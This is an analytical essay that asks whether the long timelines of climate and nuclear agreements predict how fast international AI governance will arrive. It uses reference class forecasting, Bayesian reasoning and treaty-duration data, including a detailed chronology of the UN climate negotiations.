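# Whether the slow pace of climate and nuclear agreements predicts the pace of AI governance

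## The argument from slow precedents and how reference classes work

International AI governance covers the treaties, institutions and informal rules through which governments try to manage risks from artificial intelligence that no country can manage alone. Most of what exists is voluntary. In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper from the London policy institute Chatham House, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) judged that most efforts so far stop at transparency, risk classification or voluntary restraint, and that few try to constrain the development of the most capable systems. People who want firmer agreements and people who doubt they will ever come both look to older cases to estimate how long such agreements take. They often cite climate change and nuclear weapons. The first UN climate treaty, of 1992, came 23 years before the Paris Agreement, and the bombing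 of Hiroshima came 23 years before the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which aims to stop the spread of nuclear weapons.

A clear version of the argument came from Perlo (2025), in *After Paris*, days after the AI Action Summit in Paris, the third in a series of government meetings on AI. The US and the UK had declined to sign the summit's declaration. Perlo compared the series with the COPs, the regular conferences of the countries that belong to the UN climate treaty. Governments needed 21 years of COPs to reach the Paris Agreement, he wrote, and its core provisions on cutting emissions bind nobody. He concluded that international governance does not move as quickly as AI will develop. (By the calendar it was 21 conferences in twenty years, 1995 to 2015. Counting from the Stockholm environment conference of 1972, where Perlo's own history begins, makes it 43.)

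Written out in steps, the argument goes like this:

1. Agreement on earlier global risks took decades.
2. AI governance resembles those cases in whatever made them slow.
3. So agreement on AI will take decades.
4. AI will not wait that long: the dangerous systems will arrive first.
5. So agreement will come too late.

The argument from slow precedents depends mostly on the claim that AI governance resembles them, yet that claim is usually the least argued for. Perlo himself says the analogy is not one-to-one. The dispute over climate obligations never involved national security the way AI does between the US and China. A handful of countries control advanced AI, whereas India, Russia and Brazil all matter for emissions. These differences may well have opposite effects, since rivalry makes a deal harder and needing fewer parties should make it easier.

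Perlo also considers the objection that climate diplomacy may have been slow because warming is slow, in which case a faster threat would get faster diplomacy. He replies that the climate agreements are still inadequate and that the Paris AI summit had moved away from binding commitments. That is a fair reason for pessimism about AI in early 2025, but it doesn't answer the objection. One of the main questions for a forecast is whether negotiators speed up when the threat does.

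The claim that AI will not wait has a different weakness, which is that it relies on a forecast. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) compares AI with weapons. Armies first used chemical weapons on a large scale in 1915, a ban on their use followed in 1925, and a comprehensive convention came only in 1993. Proposals to control nuclear weapons appeared within a year of their first use, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty came after 23 years. In both cases governments had seen the weapon used before they signed. For advanced AI, the paper assumes that rules must be in place before deployment, which leaves only the time between credible evidence of danger and deployment. It conjectures that this window is shorter than the historical intervals, but also warns, as many others do not, that the treaty times are observations while the AI window is a guess about the future.

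Some arguments that treaties are too slow for AI don't rely on precedents, so refuting the climate comparison would not refute them. Leicht argues in *The Early Death of International AI Governance* that governments keep changing their minds about what AI is for, so a bargain that officials strike over deepfakes or copyright falls apart when heads of government turn their attention to jobs or military power. His example is the EU's AI Act, which began as technical market regulation and nearly failed once AI became a political subject.

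### The same record, different advice

Perlo advised starting at once, with serious talks on binding agreements at the next summit and draft text ready for when the risks become concrete. Wilkinson and colleagues are at least as pessimistic about present diplomacy, but they would focus on preparing for a crisis. They think lasting regimes rarely come from foresight and more often follow a disaster. The Chernobyl accident of 1986 led to agreement on nuclear safety norms, and the financial crisis of 2007–08 produced new international rules for banks. So they want governments to have "off-the-shelf" treaties ready for when an AI crisis makes agreement possible. Leicht similarly wants narrow, modular proposals that tired leaders could adopt at two in the morning. Wilkinson and colleagues' list of crises that produced regimes can't show how often a crisis produces none, though their paper does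 include the disjointed response to COVID-19 as a cautionary tale.

In *Regulating AI Development*, a working paper from the Hoover Institution at Stanford, Koonin (2026) argues that the climate and nuclear record is a reason to stop trying to restrain AI development. He says that states comply with agreements when doing so takes little sacrifice and defect otherwise, and that restraining AI would take a large one. He would rather strengthen society's resilience and ask for some transparency from whoever leads the field. Koonin notes that the historian Niall Ferguson, also writing for Hoover, draws nearly the opposite advice from the history of nuclear arms control, recommending a rapid détente between the US and China built on AI arms control.

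Other writers reject the nuclear comparison. Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won’t work for AI*, point out that a bomb needs rare materials which leave measurable traces, while AI is largely software. They borrow from the other standard precedent, climate, and prefer an advisory body modelled on the UN's climate science panel. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) recommends the bodies that set standards for aviation and telecommunications as models.

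Advice can differ this much without anyone having misread the dates. If everyone accepted that a binding agreement would take twenty years, Perlo could argue for starting early because the work takes so long, and Koonin for putting the effort where it would bring results sooner. They would still disagree about the value of a late or partial agreement, which a timeline can't settle. Predicting the pace and choosing a policy are separate questions, and it helps to answer the first before considering how the answer would affect one's preferred policy.

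The separation is not perfect, because policy can change the pace. In *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, Wan, Tefera and colleagues (2026) analyzed a database of 128 arms control treaties from 1817 to 2021. Much of what they found is discouraging. Nearly 40% of the agreements have no oversight, and the number of new agreements with independent verification fell from 17 in the 1990s to none in the 2000s. But they also drew a lesson about timing and process. In 2007, a group of states frustrated by vetoes in the UN forum on conventional weapons began separate talks on cluster munitions, with a two-year deadline and voting instead of consensus. The talks produced a treaty that 111 states signed. If governments can choose a procedure like that, forecasting the pace of AI governance partly depends on predicting which procedure they will choose.

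### Reference class forecasting

An established way to predict how long something will take is to look at how long similar things took. The idea dates from about fifty years ago, when the psychologist Daniel Kahneman was working with a team in Israel on a textbook for a high-school course in judgement and decision making. As Flyvbjerg (2006) retells it in *From Nobel Prize to project management*, each member wrote down how many months the team still needed, and the answers ranged from 18 to 30. A colleague then asked one member, an expert on curricula, how long other teams had taken from the same stage. He said that about 40% had given up and that the rest, as far as he could recall, had all taken seven to ten years. He thought this team was slightly below average. The team carried on anyway and finished eight years later, but schools rarely used the result.

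The expert already had the information, but he still wrote down something like two years on his slip of paper. He had taken the inside view, which means predicting from the details of the case itself. To answer the question, he had to take the outside view, which means predicting from the record of similar cases. A reference class is a set of past cases similar enough to the new one to predict it. The base rate is how often or how fast something happened within that class.

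Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large building projects, turned the idea into a three-step procedure. The forecaster first picks a class of past projects that is broad enough to support statistics but narrow enough to be comparable with the new project. The forecaster then works out the distribution of outcomes in that class, using credible data on enough projects. Finally, the forecaster places the new project in that distribution, which usually means moving the first guess towards the class average and widening the range around it.

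A reference class gives a distribution of outcomes, which should include the failures. In the textbook case, no team finished before year seven, and 60% had finished by year ten. If the finishes were spread evenly across those three years, the median successful team took eight and a half years. When the teams that gave up are included, it took nine and a half years for half of all teams to finish.

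The case for this method is strong for building projects. Flyvbjerg reports that rail projects missed their cost forecasts by an average of 44.7% and roads by 20.4%, and that accuracy had not improved over 70 years, even with better engineering models. None of the several hundred forecasts that he and his colleagues reviewed had used a reference class. He concedes that the outside view can miss extreme outcomes that have no precedent, and that the right class is harder to find when the technology is new. Both problems could easily affect a forecast about AI treaties.

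The argument from slow precedents also lacks suitable data. Flyvbjerg had a large database of projects, all measured in money or passengers, whereas climate change and nuclear weapons are only two cases. The 128 treaties that Wan and colleagues studied look more like a proper sample, but the team counted oversight provisions and did not time the negotiations. A database of agreements also leaves out talks that never produced one, which is like ignoring the 40% of teams in Kahneman's story that never finished.

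### One case, many classes

Even with good data, a forecaster must choose a reference class for the new case. Any case belongs to many classes, which give different predictions, and no rule settles which to use. This is the reference class problem. Manheim (2020), in *Multitudinous outside views*, illustrates it with the life expectancy of Kim Jong Un. North Korean men live to 68 on average. In Kim's family, a brother died at 46, his father at 70 and his grandfather at 82. A better class might be dictators, or dictators of small countries, or dictators of small nuclear powers who know what happened to Gaddafi after he gave up his weapons programme. The last of these fits Kim closely but has no other members.

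Manheim argues that a reference class always rests on some model of the world. A demographer and a political scientist sort the same man differently because they have different ideas about what kills people. Perlo groups AI diplomacy with environmental conferences, while Leicht puts it close to disarmament because verification would expose secrets. AI Frontiers groups it with the regulation of general-purpose technologies, which, like electricity, spread through the whole economy. Each choice depends on a theory of what makes agreement hard. *If AI is normal technology, history is not reassuring* (2026) raises the same problem for a related question, how much harm big technological changes do at first. It considers whether AI belongs with past technological revolutions or with the emergence of a new and smarter species. Either way, the past cases are so few and so varied that beliefs about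 what is different this time could easily outweigh the base rate.

Much of what is called reference class forecasting is really analogy, which is useful for suggesting mechanisms. In Perlo's account of the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, for example, the treaty exempted China from cuts, American politicians thought this unfairly favored a competitor, and the US never ratified. One well-understood case like this is enough to teach negotiators to watch for the same failure in AI agreements. Estimating how probable that failure is, or how many years of delay it would cause, requires a distribution, and so a reference class with a decent number of members.

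An analogy can be useful even where it fails. Koonin calls the nuclear comparison instructive because it fails on detection, which he considers the point that matters. Inspectors can find an enrichment plant, but he sees no equivalent way to detect a training run. Whether or not he is right about training runs, the comparison shows that detection is a question to investigate.

A rough test separates reference-class reasoning from analogy. If the new case differs from the members of the class more than they differ from one another, the reasoning is analogy. Power stations and warheads have so little in common that AI may well differ from them no more than they differ from each other. But a class broad enough to include agreements on both would also include many other treaties, some of them quick, so its distribution of speeds would be very wide.

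### When a precedent counts as evidence

A slow precedent is evidence that AI governance will be slow only if the precedent is more probable in a world where AI governance will be slow than in one where it will be fast. This can be the case when the same cause slows both. If treaties are slow for a general reason, such as the need for every major power to consent, then that reason slowed the climate talks and will slow AI talks too, so the pace of the climate talks is evidence about the pace of AI talks. But if the climate talks were slow because whole economies ran on fossil fuels, they would have been slow whether AI governance turns out to be slow or fast.

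Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability on new evidence, makes this exact. In its odds form:

**odds of slow to fast, after the evidence = odds of slow to fast, before × P(evidence if slow) ÷ P(evidence if fast)**

Here P means "the probability of". The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio, and it measures how much the evidence is worth.

In this example with invented numbers, AI governance is "slow" if a binding agreement takes more than twenty years from the first talks, and "fast" if it takes less. A reader starts undecided, at odds of 1 to 1. She thinks slow climate talks had a probability of 0.8 if AI governance will be slow, and 0.4 if it will be fast. The ratio is 2, so her odds become 2 to 1, and her probability of slow AI governance rises from 50% to about 67%. Her neighbour also starts undecided and agrees with her on every date in the history of climate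 diplomacy, but he blames the delay almost entirely on fossil fuels and puts the two probabilities at 0.8 and 0.7. His ratio is about 1.14, so his probability rises only to about 53%.

The nuclear precedent adds less evidence than the climate one, because anyone who thinks a general cause slowed the climate talks should already expect it to have slowed the nuclear ones. Once she knows about climate, the reader might give slow nuclear talks a probability of 0.9 in the slow world and 0.75 in the fast one. That is a ratio of 1.2, which takes her odds to 2.4 to 1, or about 71%. If the nuclear precedent were independent of the climate one and also had a ratio of 2, her odds would reach 4 to 1, or 80%.

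The strength of a slow precedent as evidence also depends on how someone found it. Many treaties have been slow, so anyone looking for a slow one will find it whether AI governance turns out slow or fast. Because the probability of finding an example is close to 1 either way, the likelihood ratio is also close to 1, and the example is almost no evidence about the pace of AI governance. A slow case is stronger evidence when it appears in a sample that someone chose before knowing how long each agreement took.

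### Picking the class that gives the wanted answer

Some forecasters would like to stop using the phrase "outside view". It originally meant reference class forecasting, the method tested in the experiments that established its reputation. People now also use it for extending a trend, deferring to experts, and the feeling that a claim sounds too much like science fiction. These can all be useful, but calling them the "outside view" gives them credit from experiments that didn't test them. The forecasters propose naming the specific method instead. Someone who says that AI treaties take decades on the outside view would then have to say which treaties they are relying on, how many, and why they chose those.

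Disputes over reference classes often become what Armstrong (2017), in *The Outside View isn’t magic*, calls "reference class tennis", in which each side insists that the examples it likes belong in the class and the other side's don't. He is particularly suspicious of grand patterns built on a few data points, because a few points can line up by coincidence, especially when the person who sees the pattern also chose the points. The argument that AI governance will take decades because climate and nuclear agreements did is based on two data points.

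His solution is to find an explanation good enough that we no longer need a reference class. He uses Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. If we know only that this tends to happen, people can keep proposing rival reference classes for a new case. Once we understand that it happens because people can manipulate the measure and gain by doing so, we can also say when the law will fail. A central bank can target economic growth without much trouble, since no single shoe factory gains by faking its contribution. With an equally good explanation of why climate agreement was slow, we could judge directly whether AI is an exception. But treaties are few, and explanations of them are much harder to test than explanations of school exam scores.

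In a 2023 interview excerpted on the blog Conversable Economist, Kahneman said he was no longer the expert on choosing a reference class, but he thought Flyvbjerg would suggest picking several classes that the problem belongs to and looking at the statistics of each. If they roughly agree, the forecast is probably about right. If they don't, "you need to do some more thinking." Manheim, drawing on his own experience as a forecaster, similarly recommends consulting several models.

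The reference classes for AI do disagree, and the cluster munitions treaty shows what extra thinking this requires. Two sets of talks dealt with the same weapons in the same years, but one stalled while the other produced the treaty within its two-year deadline. A large part of the difference is that the treaty did not need the agreement of the US, Russia and China, which never signed it. Anyone using that short interval to forecast AI governance must therefore first decide whether an agreement without the US and China would count. It might for a shared norm against some use of AI, but it is hard to see how it could for limits on the most advanced systems, which those two countries lead the world in building.

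## Choosing what to time, and how long treaties usually take

The 23-year figures for climate and nuclear weapons measure different things. The climate figure is the time between two treaties, while the nuclear figure is the time from the first use of a weapon to a treaty. The climate figure can't be measured from the first harm, as the nuclear one is, because the first damage from warming has no clear date.

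An interval is the time between a stated starting event and a stated finishing event, and "how long did it take?" has no answer until someone names both. The usual starts are the discovery of the technology or problem, the first warning, scientific consensus about the danger, the first written proposal for an agreement, and the opening of talks. The usual finishes are a declaration that binds nobody, the signature of a treaty, its entry into force (the date on which it becomes legally binding on the states that ratified it), and a measurable effect on what people do. That makes twenty possible pairings. These are the ones that seem most useful for AI:

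| From | To | Question about AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Opening of talks | Signature | If governments started negotiating now, when might they have a treaty? |
| First written proposal | Opening of talks | How long can a proposal wait before governments take it up? |
| Scientific consensus | Declaration or signature | Once experts agree on a danger, how quickly do governments respond? |
| First warning | Entry into force | Do early warnings leave enough time for binding rules? |
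| Discovery | Measurable effect | How long do people live with a new technology before international rules change how they use it? |

Forecasters can easily measure an interval from one event and then count it from another. If negotiators usually need two years from the opening of talks, we should expect an AI treaty two years from now only if talks open now. Oliver Guest's *Prospects for AI safety agreements between countries*, which forecasts a US–China agreement on training runs, avoids this mistake by measuring from a "risk awareness moment" to signature. After that moment, concern about extreme AI risk makes extreme measures possible, though not inevitable.

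### One treaty, timed several ways

The Arms Trade Treaty, which sets common standards for selling conventional weapons across borders, shows how much the choice of what to time matters. The problem it addresses has no discovery date, since people have always traded weapons. The League of Nations drafted a convention that states never adopted. Peter Woolcott's *Arms Trade Treaty* (2014) traces the modern effort to the early 1990s, when the five permanent members of the UN Security Council tried to write guidelines for arms sales and gave up by 1992. In 1997 a group of Nobel Peace Prize laureates proposed an international code of conduct. A 1999 Red Cross study found that the easy availability of weapons was a major cause of civilian suffering, which is the closest equivalent here to a scientific consensus. In 2001 a UN conference agreed on a non-binding programme covering only small arms.

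Seven governments sponsored the first UN resolution on an arms trade treaty in 2006. Experts met in 2008, a working group met in 2009, and Reaching Critical Will's *Arms Trade Treaty* dates the first preparatory session to July 2010. A four-week negotiating conference in July 2012 ended without agreement. At a second conference in March 2013, Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus. Five days later, the General Assembly adopted the text by 154 votes to 3. NTI's *Arms Trade Treaty (ATT)* gives 3 June 2013 as the date the treaty opened for signature. The treaty entered into force on 24 December 2014, after reaching the 50 ratifications it needed.

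The table gives the intervals in years. They are approximate where the start is known only to the year.

| Start | Non-binding programme on small arms (July 2001) | Open for signature (June 2013) | Entry into force (December 2014) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Laureates' code (May 1997) | 4.2 | 16 | 17.6 |
| Red Cross study (1999) | about 2 | about 14 | 15–16 |
| First UN resolution on a treaty (2006) | – | 6–7 | 8–9 |
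| First preparatory session (July 2010) | – | 2.9 | 4.5 |
| Negotiating conference opens (July 2012) | – | 0.9 | 2.5 |

The treaty took either eleven months or nearly eighteen years, depending on what is timed. Counting from the early discussions, loosely dated to 2000, gives thirteen years to signature and fifteen to entry into force. Counting from the League's draft gives at least 67 years to signature, because the League dissolved in 1946. All of these figures are correct, so an advocate can choose whichever supports their case.

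More than fifteen of the seventeen and a half years had passed before the negotiating conference opened. If that is typical, forecasters of AI governance should focus less on how fast diplomats negotiate and more on what leads them to start. One treaty can't show that it is typical, but the larger surveys below also suggest it is.

The finishing date also depended on a procedural rule. The resolution that convened the last conference required its president to report back to the General Assembly, which let supporters put the text to a vote there. Under a strict consensus rule without that option, three states could have kept the treaty unfinished.

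The table has no column for measurable effect. Woolcott wrote before the treaty was in force, and he could only say that its impact would depend on how states implemented it.

### How long negotiations last

For a long time, political scientists had almost no data on how long treaties take to negotiate. Gilligan and Simonelli (2006), in *International Multilateral Agreement Negotiations*, wrote that systematic work was "seriously lacking" and introduced a database of 170 agreements that recorded how long the talks lasted, who made the first proposal and how many states took part. Simonelli (2011), in *Bargaining over International Multilateral Agreements*, then used data on 168 agreements to look for causes of delay. When an international organization made the first proposal, talks on security took longer and talks on other subjects took less time. This makes AI negotiations harder to forecast,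 because they could fall into either category. A single average across all 168 agreements would also combine two kinds of negotiation that respond differently to a first proposal from an international organization.

Trade talks are easier to time because governments announce them. *Why Do Trade Negotiations Take So Long?* (2012) covered 88 regional trade agreements from 1988 to 2009 and measured the time from the announcement that talks would begin to the announcement of a deal. The average was 28 months, and talks took longer when more countries took part. These figures are slightly shorter than they would be if measured to the official signature, the usual endpoint, which often came weeks or months after the deal.

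The most optimistic figures come from Knowledge Ecology International, a group that works on intellectual property. The US government had argued against a treaty on copyright exceptions for people with disabilities, partly because treaties take so long. In reply, the group listed 16 successful negotiations and timed only the drafting of the text. By its count, all 16 took less than four years, 13 took less than three, and 9 took less than two.

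These numbers need some care because the list contains only successes, most of them concern intellectual property, and several are not treaties. The group also gives three and a half years for TRIPS, the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property, which looks wrong by its own dates. It says that work on the text began after a decision in April 1989 and ended in December 1993, more than four and a half years later.

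However, the measured time depends mostly on the chosen starting point. The Patent Law Treaty is listed at one to two years because a new committee took it up in 1998 and a conference adopted it in 2000. But the UN's intellectual property agency had first proposed such a treaty in 1983, 17 years before adoption, and experts worked on a more ambitious version from 1984 to 1990 before it stalled. The disability treaty itself had a similar history. An expert first proposed it in 1985, and governments were still discussing a timetable in 2010. So the survey is decent evidence that drafting is quick once governments have agreed on what they want to draft, but it provides very little evidence about how long they take to agree.

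### From signature to entry into force

After signature, treaties take more time to enter into force while national governments ratify them. Knowledge Ecology International also tabulated this lag for about fifty agreements. The median was 3.56 years for intellectual property treaties and 1.86 years for the others. The mean for the others was 3.42 years, but the table dates the landmine convention's entry into force to 2009 instead of 1999. Correcting that lowers the mean to about 2.9 years and the median to 1.81. The averages also leave out agreements that had not entered into force, which makes the wait look shorter than it is.

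In the table, the lag does not seem to depend on how many ratifications a treaty requires. The intellectual property treaties typically required five and the others twenty, yet the others were quicker. The Arms Trade Treaty needed fifty and entered into force in about a year and a half. The more recent agreement on biodiversity in the high seas took about 2.6 years, a little longer than the median. States adopted it in June 2023, and the United Nations Treaty Collection gives 17 January 2026 as the date of entry into force.

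Drafting and ratification together take roughly three to five and a half years, counting one to two years for drafting and using the two medians for ratification. This sum is rough because the two surveys cover different agreements, and it describes successful negotiations that began with a fairly clear brief. It is far shorter than the decades in the argument from slow precedents, mostly because it is measured from a later starting point.

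### Fewer treaties since 2000

Another problem with any average over the whole period since 1945 is that governments now make fewer treaties. Pauwelyn, Wessel and Wouters (2014), in *When Structures Become Shackles*, counted between 34 and 37 new treaties per decade from the 1950s to the 1990s, and 20 in the 2000s. That is a fall of about 44%, from about 3.6 a year to 2. Kravik (2021), in *An analysis of stagnation in multilateral law-making*, cites this study for the decline but gives the earlier per-decade counts as yearly ones. Kravik writes that the UN Secretary-General received at least 34 new multilateral treaties in every one of the fifty years before 2000 and fewer than two a year since, which would be a fall of some 95%.

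Other counts also show the fall. Pauwelyn and colleagues found 406 multilateral entries in the broader UN treaty series for the 1990s and 262 for the 2000s. *An Empirical Look at U.S. Treaty Practice* (Buys 2014) reports that the US became a party to 105 multilateral treaties in the 1990s and 62 in the following decade. Pauwelyn and colleagues reported no new treaties for 2011 to 2013, but they overlooked the Arms Trade Treaty, so the drop after 2010 is slightly smaller than their count suggests.

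The decline makes long-run averages a weaker guide to how long treaties take, for two reasons. By the counts of Pauwelyn and colleagues, 178 of the 198 treaties deposited between 1950 and the end of the 2000s date from before 2000, so an average over that period mostly describes the Cold War and the 1990s. The average can also stay the same while agreement becomes much less likely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that governments open ten negotiations in each of two periods, that eight succeed in the earlier period and four in the later one, and that every success takes four years. Completed treaties took four years in both periods, but the chance of having a treaty four years after talks open has dropped from 80% to 40%.

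How far this applies to AI depends on why the number of new treaties fell. If governments had already covered most subjects, the decline would be weak evidence about a new one. Kravik grants that this explains part of the decline, but argues from a series of recent attempts that states still regularly seek new treaties and fail to get them, mainly because the great powers cannot or will not agree to new binding rules. Pauwelyn and colleagues put more weight on a shift to informal cooperation among regulators, companies and experts, often in fields such as finance and the internet where nobody proposes a treaty. If Kravik is right, a binding AI treaty should be harder to get than the postwar average implies. If Pauwelyn and colleagues are right, the same may be true of a treaty, but informal rules could come sooner, so the forecast depends even more on whether it counts informal rules or only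 a binding treaty.

Kravik was probably too pessimistic in at least one case. He thought a planned UN convention on cybercrime was highly unlikely to attract much support beyond the states that had voted to start the talks. The General Assembly adopted the convention in December 2024 after five years of negotiation, and UN News' *65 nations sign first UN treaty to fight cybercrime* (2025) reports the signing in October 2025. Five years is still longer than any drafting time in the intellectual property survey.

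### When an agreement starts to matter

Signature is a poor endpoint for timing an agreement if the aim is to change behaviour. Steven Hoffman and his team spent ten years gathering every quantitative study they could find of what treaties had achieved, 224 in all. Poirier and Hoffman report in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that only treaties on trade and finance consistently produced their intended effects. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security showed no measurable effect overall. In these fields, enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion from a treaty body, was the only design choice that seemed to help. Complaint procedures, oversight and transparency made no detectable difference.

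In Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*, Hoffman says that studies of ratification found much smaller effects than studies of signature, and studies of entry into force found none. He and Poirier suspect that effective treaties work by changing what governments regard as normal during negotiation and signing. If so, signature may be roughly the right date to use for a treaty that has an effect. But neither signature nor quick entry into force shows that a treaty works. The Convention on the Rights of the Child entered into force in under ten months, faster than any other agreement outside intellectual property in Knowledge Ecology International's table. In Hoffman's review, it was also the treaty most associated with harmful effects, including more child labour. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments may sign such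 treaties for the diplomatic credit, knowing they will face few consequences for breaking them.

Where the review found no effect, the reason may be that few people have studied the treaty well, as Poirier and Hoffman acknowledge for several fields. The Wilson Quarterly's *Not Just Window Dressing* describes a study by the sociologist Wade Cole of four UN human rights treaties in 148 countries. Cole concluded that the treaties do more good than critics think. He separated countries that had ratified from those that had only signed, and took account of the reservations they had attached. Grouping those countries together could easily hide an effect.

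Even so, a forecast of when an agreement would restrain AI developers should probably use agreements with real enforcement as its reference class, and the averages above don't separate these out. Trade agreements come closest, and at 28 months they were fairly quick, but they offer each member something it wants in return for compliance. Trade talks took longer when more countries took part, and Hoffman's team found signs that treaties from larger forums achieved less. Both findings favour a small group, as long as it includes the states whose behaviour has to change.

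## How long climate agreements took, and why

The UN climate talks admitted every country from the beginning, and they have produced three treaties. The Framework Convention of 1992 set the aim of preventing dangerous climate change but put no binding limits on emissions. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding limits, but only for industrialised countries. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, every country chooses its own target and reports on its progress.

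### The record

| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 1896 | Svante Arrhenius calculates how far carbon dioxide could warm the Earth |
| June 1972 | The UN conference in Stockholm raises climate change |
| 1979 | The first World Climate Conference expresses concern |
| 1988 | Two UN agencies found the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) to assess the science |
| 21 December 1990 | The UN General Assembly decides to open treaty talks |
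| 4 February 1991 | Talks begin near Washington |
| 9 May 1992 | Negotiators adopt the Framework Convention |
| 21 March 1994 | The Framework Convention enters into force |
| 7 April 1995 | The Berlin Mandate opens talks on binding limits |
| 11 December 1997 | Governments adopt the Kyoto Protocol |
| 16 February 2005 | The Kyoto Protocol enters into force |
| December 2007 | The Bali Action Plan opens talks on a broader agreement |
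| December 2009 | The Copenhagen conference ends with a political accord and no treaty |
| December 2011 | The Durban conference opens talks on an agreement for all countries |
| 12 December 2015 | Governments adopt the Paris Agreement |
| 4 November 2016 | The Paris Agreement enters into force |

Arrhenius's work is a poor starting point for measuring the delay, because he thought a warmer world would be pleasant. His main paper appeared in 1896, though the UNFCCC secretariat's *A Brief History of the Climate Change Convention* (1997) dates his work to 1898 and describes it as a warning. The First World Climate Conference, in 1979, is a better candidate for the first official warning. According to SPREP, an environmental body of the Pacific island states, the conference expressed concern about "significant extended regional and even global changes of climate". The first binding limits on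 emissions took effect 26 years later.

Counting from scientific agreement gives a much shorter interval. The IPCC published its first report in 1990. The IPCC's *Timeline* (2023) records that the UN General Assembly noted the findings and decided to open treaty talks the same year. Governments had a treaty two years later. But *International Cooperation*, a history from the American Institute of Physics, describes each of the panel's reports as more definite than the last, so 1990 is a debatable date for a consensus.

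The next table gives the intervals in years. A mandate is the decision to have negotiators write an agreement, and adoption is their approval of the final text.

| Talks | Mandate to adoption | Adoption to entry into force | Mandate to entry into force |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Framework Convention | 1.4 | 1.9 | 3.2 |
| Kyoto Protocol | 2.7 | 7.2 | 9.9 |
| Bali to Copenhagen | about 2, no treaty | – | – |
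| Paris Agreement | 4.0 | 0.9 | 4.9 |

Each successful negotiation took between about one and four years, and together they took about eight of the 27 years between the founding of the IPCC and the adoption of the Paris Agreement. Of the other 19 years, about two came before the first mandate, three between the Framework Convention and the Berlin Mandate, and 14 between Kyoto and Durban.

The 27-year figure also depends on which event is counted as the end. The world already had a climate treaty with very broad support four years after the IPCC was founded. The UN's official history, *United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change* (UN Audiovisual Library of International Law), records that 154 states had signed it by the end of the Rio conference in June 1992. It took until 2015 to reach an agreement under which nearly every country pledged to do something specific about its own emissions.

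Negotiators partly chose how long the talks lasted. The General Assembly wanted the Framework Convention ready for Rio in 1992. The UN Audiovisual Library of International Law's *Kyoto Protocol to the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change* records that the Berlin Mandate called for a result in 1997. Durban called for one by 2015. Negotiators met all three deadlines, partly by adjusting what they agreed on. *Climate convention negotiations face difficulties, but 1992 target feasible, chairman says* reports that the first two weeks of talks in 1991 settled only procedure. The text that followed fifteen months later asked rich countries to return their emissions to 1990 levels by 2000, but did not oblige them to.

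The Paris talks went much the same way. In *Paris Agreement*, a history written for the UN, Bodansky (2021) writes that slow initial progress had been the pattern in climate negotiations from the start. Governments at Durban couldn't agree on the legal form of the new agreement, so they asked for "a protocol, another legal instrument or an agreed outcome with legal force". More than three of the four years between Durban and Paris passed before the working group had a negotiating text. The intervals therefore show how long governments took to reach terms they could all accept by a deadline they had set themselves, and give little evidence of how long a stricter agreement would have taken.

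### Why it took so long

Several of the usual explanations for the slow pace applied as much in 1991 as in 2005. Countries could gain by leaving the cuts to others, more than 150 states took part, and the talks ran by consensus. Governments still adopted a treaty within seventeen months of the mandate to negotiate one. These causes therefore probably explain the weakness of the agreements better than the fourteen years between Kyoto and Durban. The evidence points more to the US Senate and the dispute between rich and developing countries as causes of that delay.

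A country pays the whole cost of cutting its emissions but gets only part of the benefit. In a hypothetical case, a cut costs one country $10 billion and prevents $30 billion of damage worldwide, including $2 billion in that country. The world gains $20 billion overall, but the country loses $8 billion. Each government would therefore like to free-ride, letting the others cut emissions while it does not.

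If the incentive to free-ride is strong, agreements should be either broad and weak or narrow and strict, and they roughly fit that pattern. The Framework Convention and the Paris Agreement cover nearly every country but don't require any particular cut in emissions. Kyoto set binding targets for its industrialised members, but Bodansky writes that relatively few countries would accept further targets when it came up for extension. Free-riding can't explain everything, though, because many countries have cut emissions that no treaty obliged them to cut. By the UN's count, 63 countries reduced their emissions in 2025.

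One explanation for the slow pace is that governments pay for emissions cuts now, while most of the benefit goes to people decades later. The agreements' dates fit this explanation. Kyoto's limits, adopted in 1997, applied to the years 2008 to 2012. The Durban mandate of 2011 asked for an agreement that would take effect from 2020, according to the UNFCCC's *Ad Hoc Working Group on the Durban Platform for Enhanced Action (ADP)*. Few of the leaders who approved these texts could expect to be in office when the obligations began. But the lead times were also long because power stations take years to replace, so the dates are weak evidence at best.

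Having many parties may slow climate talks less than having a few large ones that disagree. The Framework Convention now has 198 members, and trade talks tend to last longer when more countries join, but the most crowded climate talks were not reliably the slowest. The US and China helped settle the largest one in November 2014, when they announced a formula for how duties should differ between countries. The formula added the words "in light of different national circumstances" to the old principle, and Bodansky lists it among the milestones on the way to Paris.

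Rich and developing countries have disputed who should act first throughout the climate negotiations. Climate Policy Info Hub describes this as a key challenge of the 1991–92 talks, where states had to decide how far responsibility should depend on past emissions and wealth. They agreed on "common but differentiated responsibilities" and listed the developed countries in Annex I. In Berlin in 1995, they found the listed countries' commitments "not adequate", in the words of the UN Audiovisual Library of International Law, and mandated talks on stricter ones, but ruled out any new commitments for developing countries.

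Exempting developing countries from emissions limits was reasonable in 1995, when rich countries had caused most of the accumulated warming. But it meant that Kyoto did not limit emissions in the countries where they were growing fastest. China now produces 32% of the world's fossil carbon dioxide. The Durban mandate dropped the reference to the lists that divided countries into these groups, and the Paris Agreement lets each country choose its own target. Governments took twenty years, from Berlin to Paris, to replace the old arrangement. Only then did nearly all of them offer pledges, with more than 180 doing so by the opening of the Paris conference. I would give this division more weight than any other cause of the delay, since participation changed when the rule did.

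The US can ratify a treaty only with the consent of two-thirds of the Senate. The Senate gave that consent in 1992, and the US became the first industrialised country to ratify the Framework Convention, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* on the American withdrawal. In July 1997, however, the Senate voted 95–0 for a resolution against signing any agreement that limited the emissions of industrialised countries without also limiting those of developing ones. Negotiators had already agreed in 1995 to exempt developing countries from such limits. The US signed the Kyoto Protocol in November 1998 but never ratified it.

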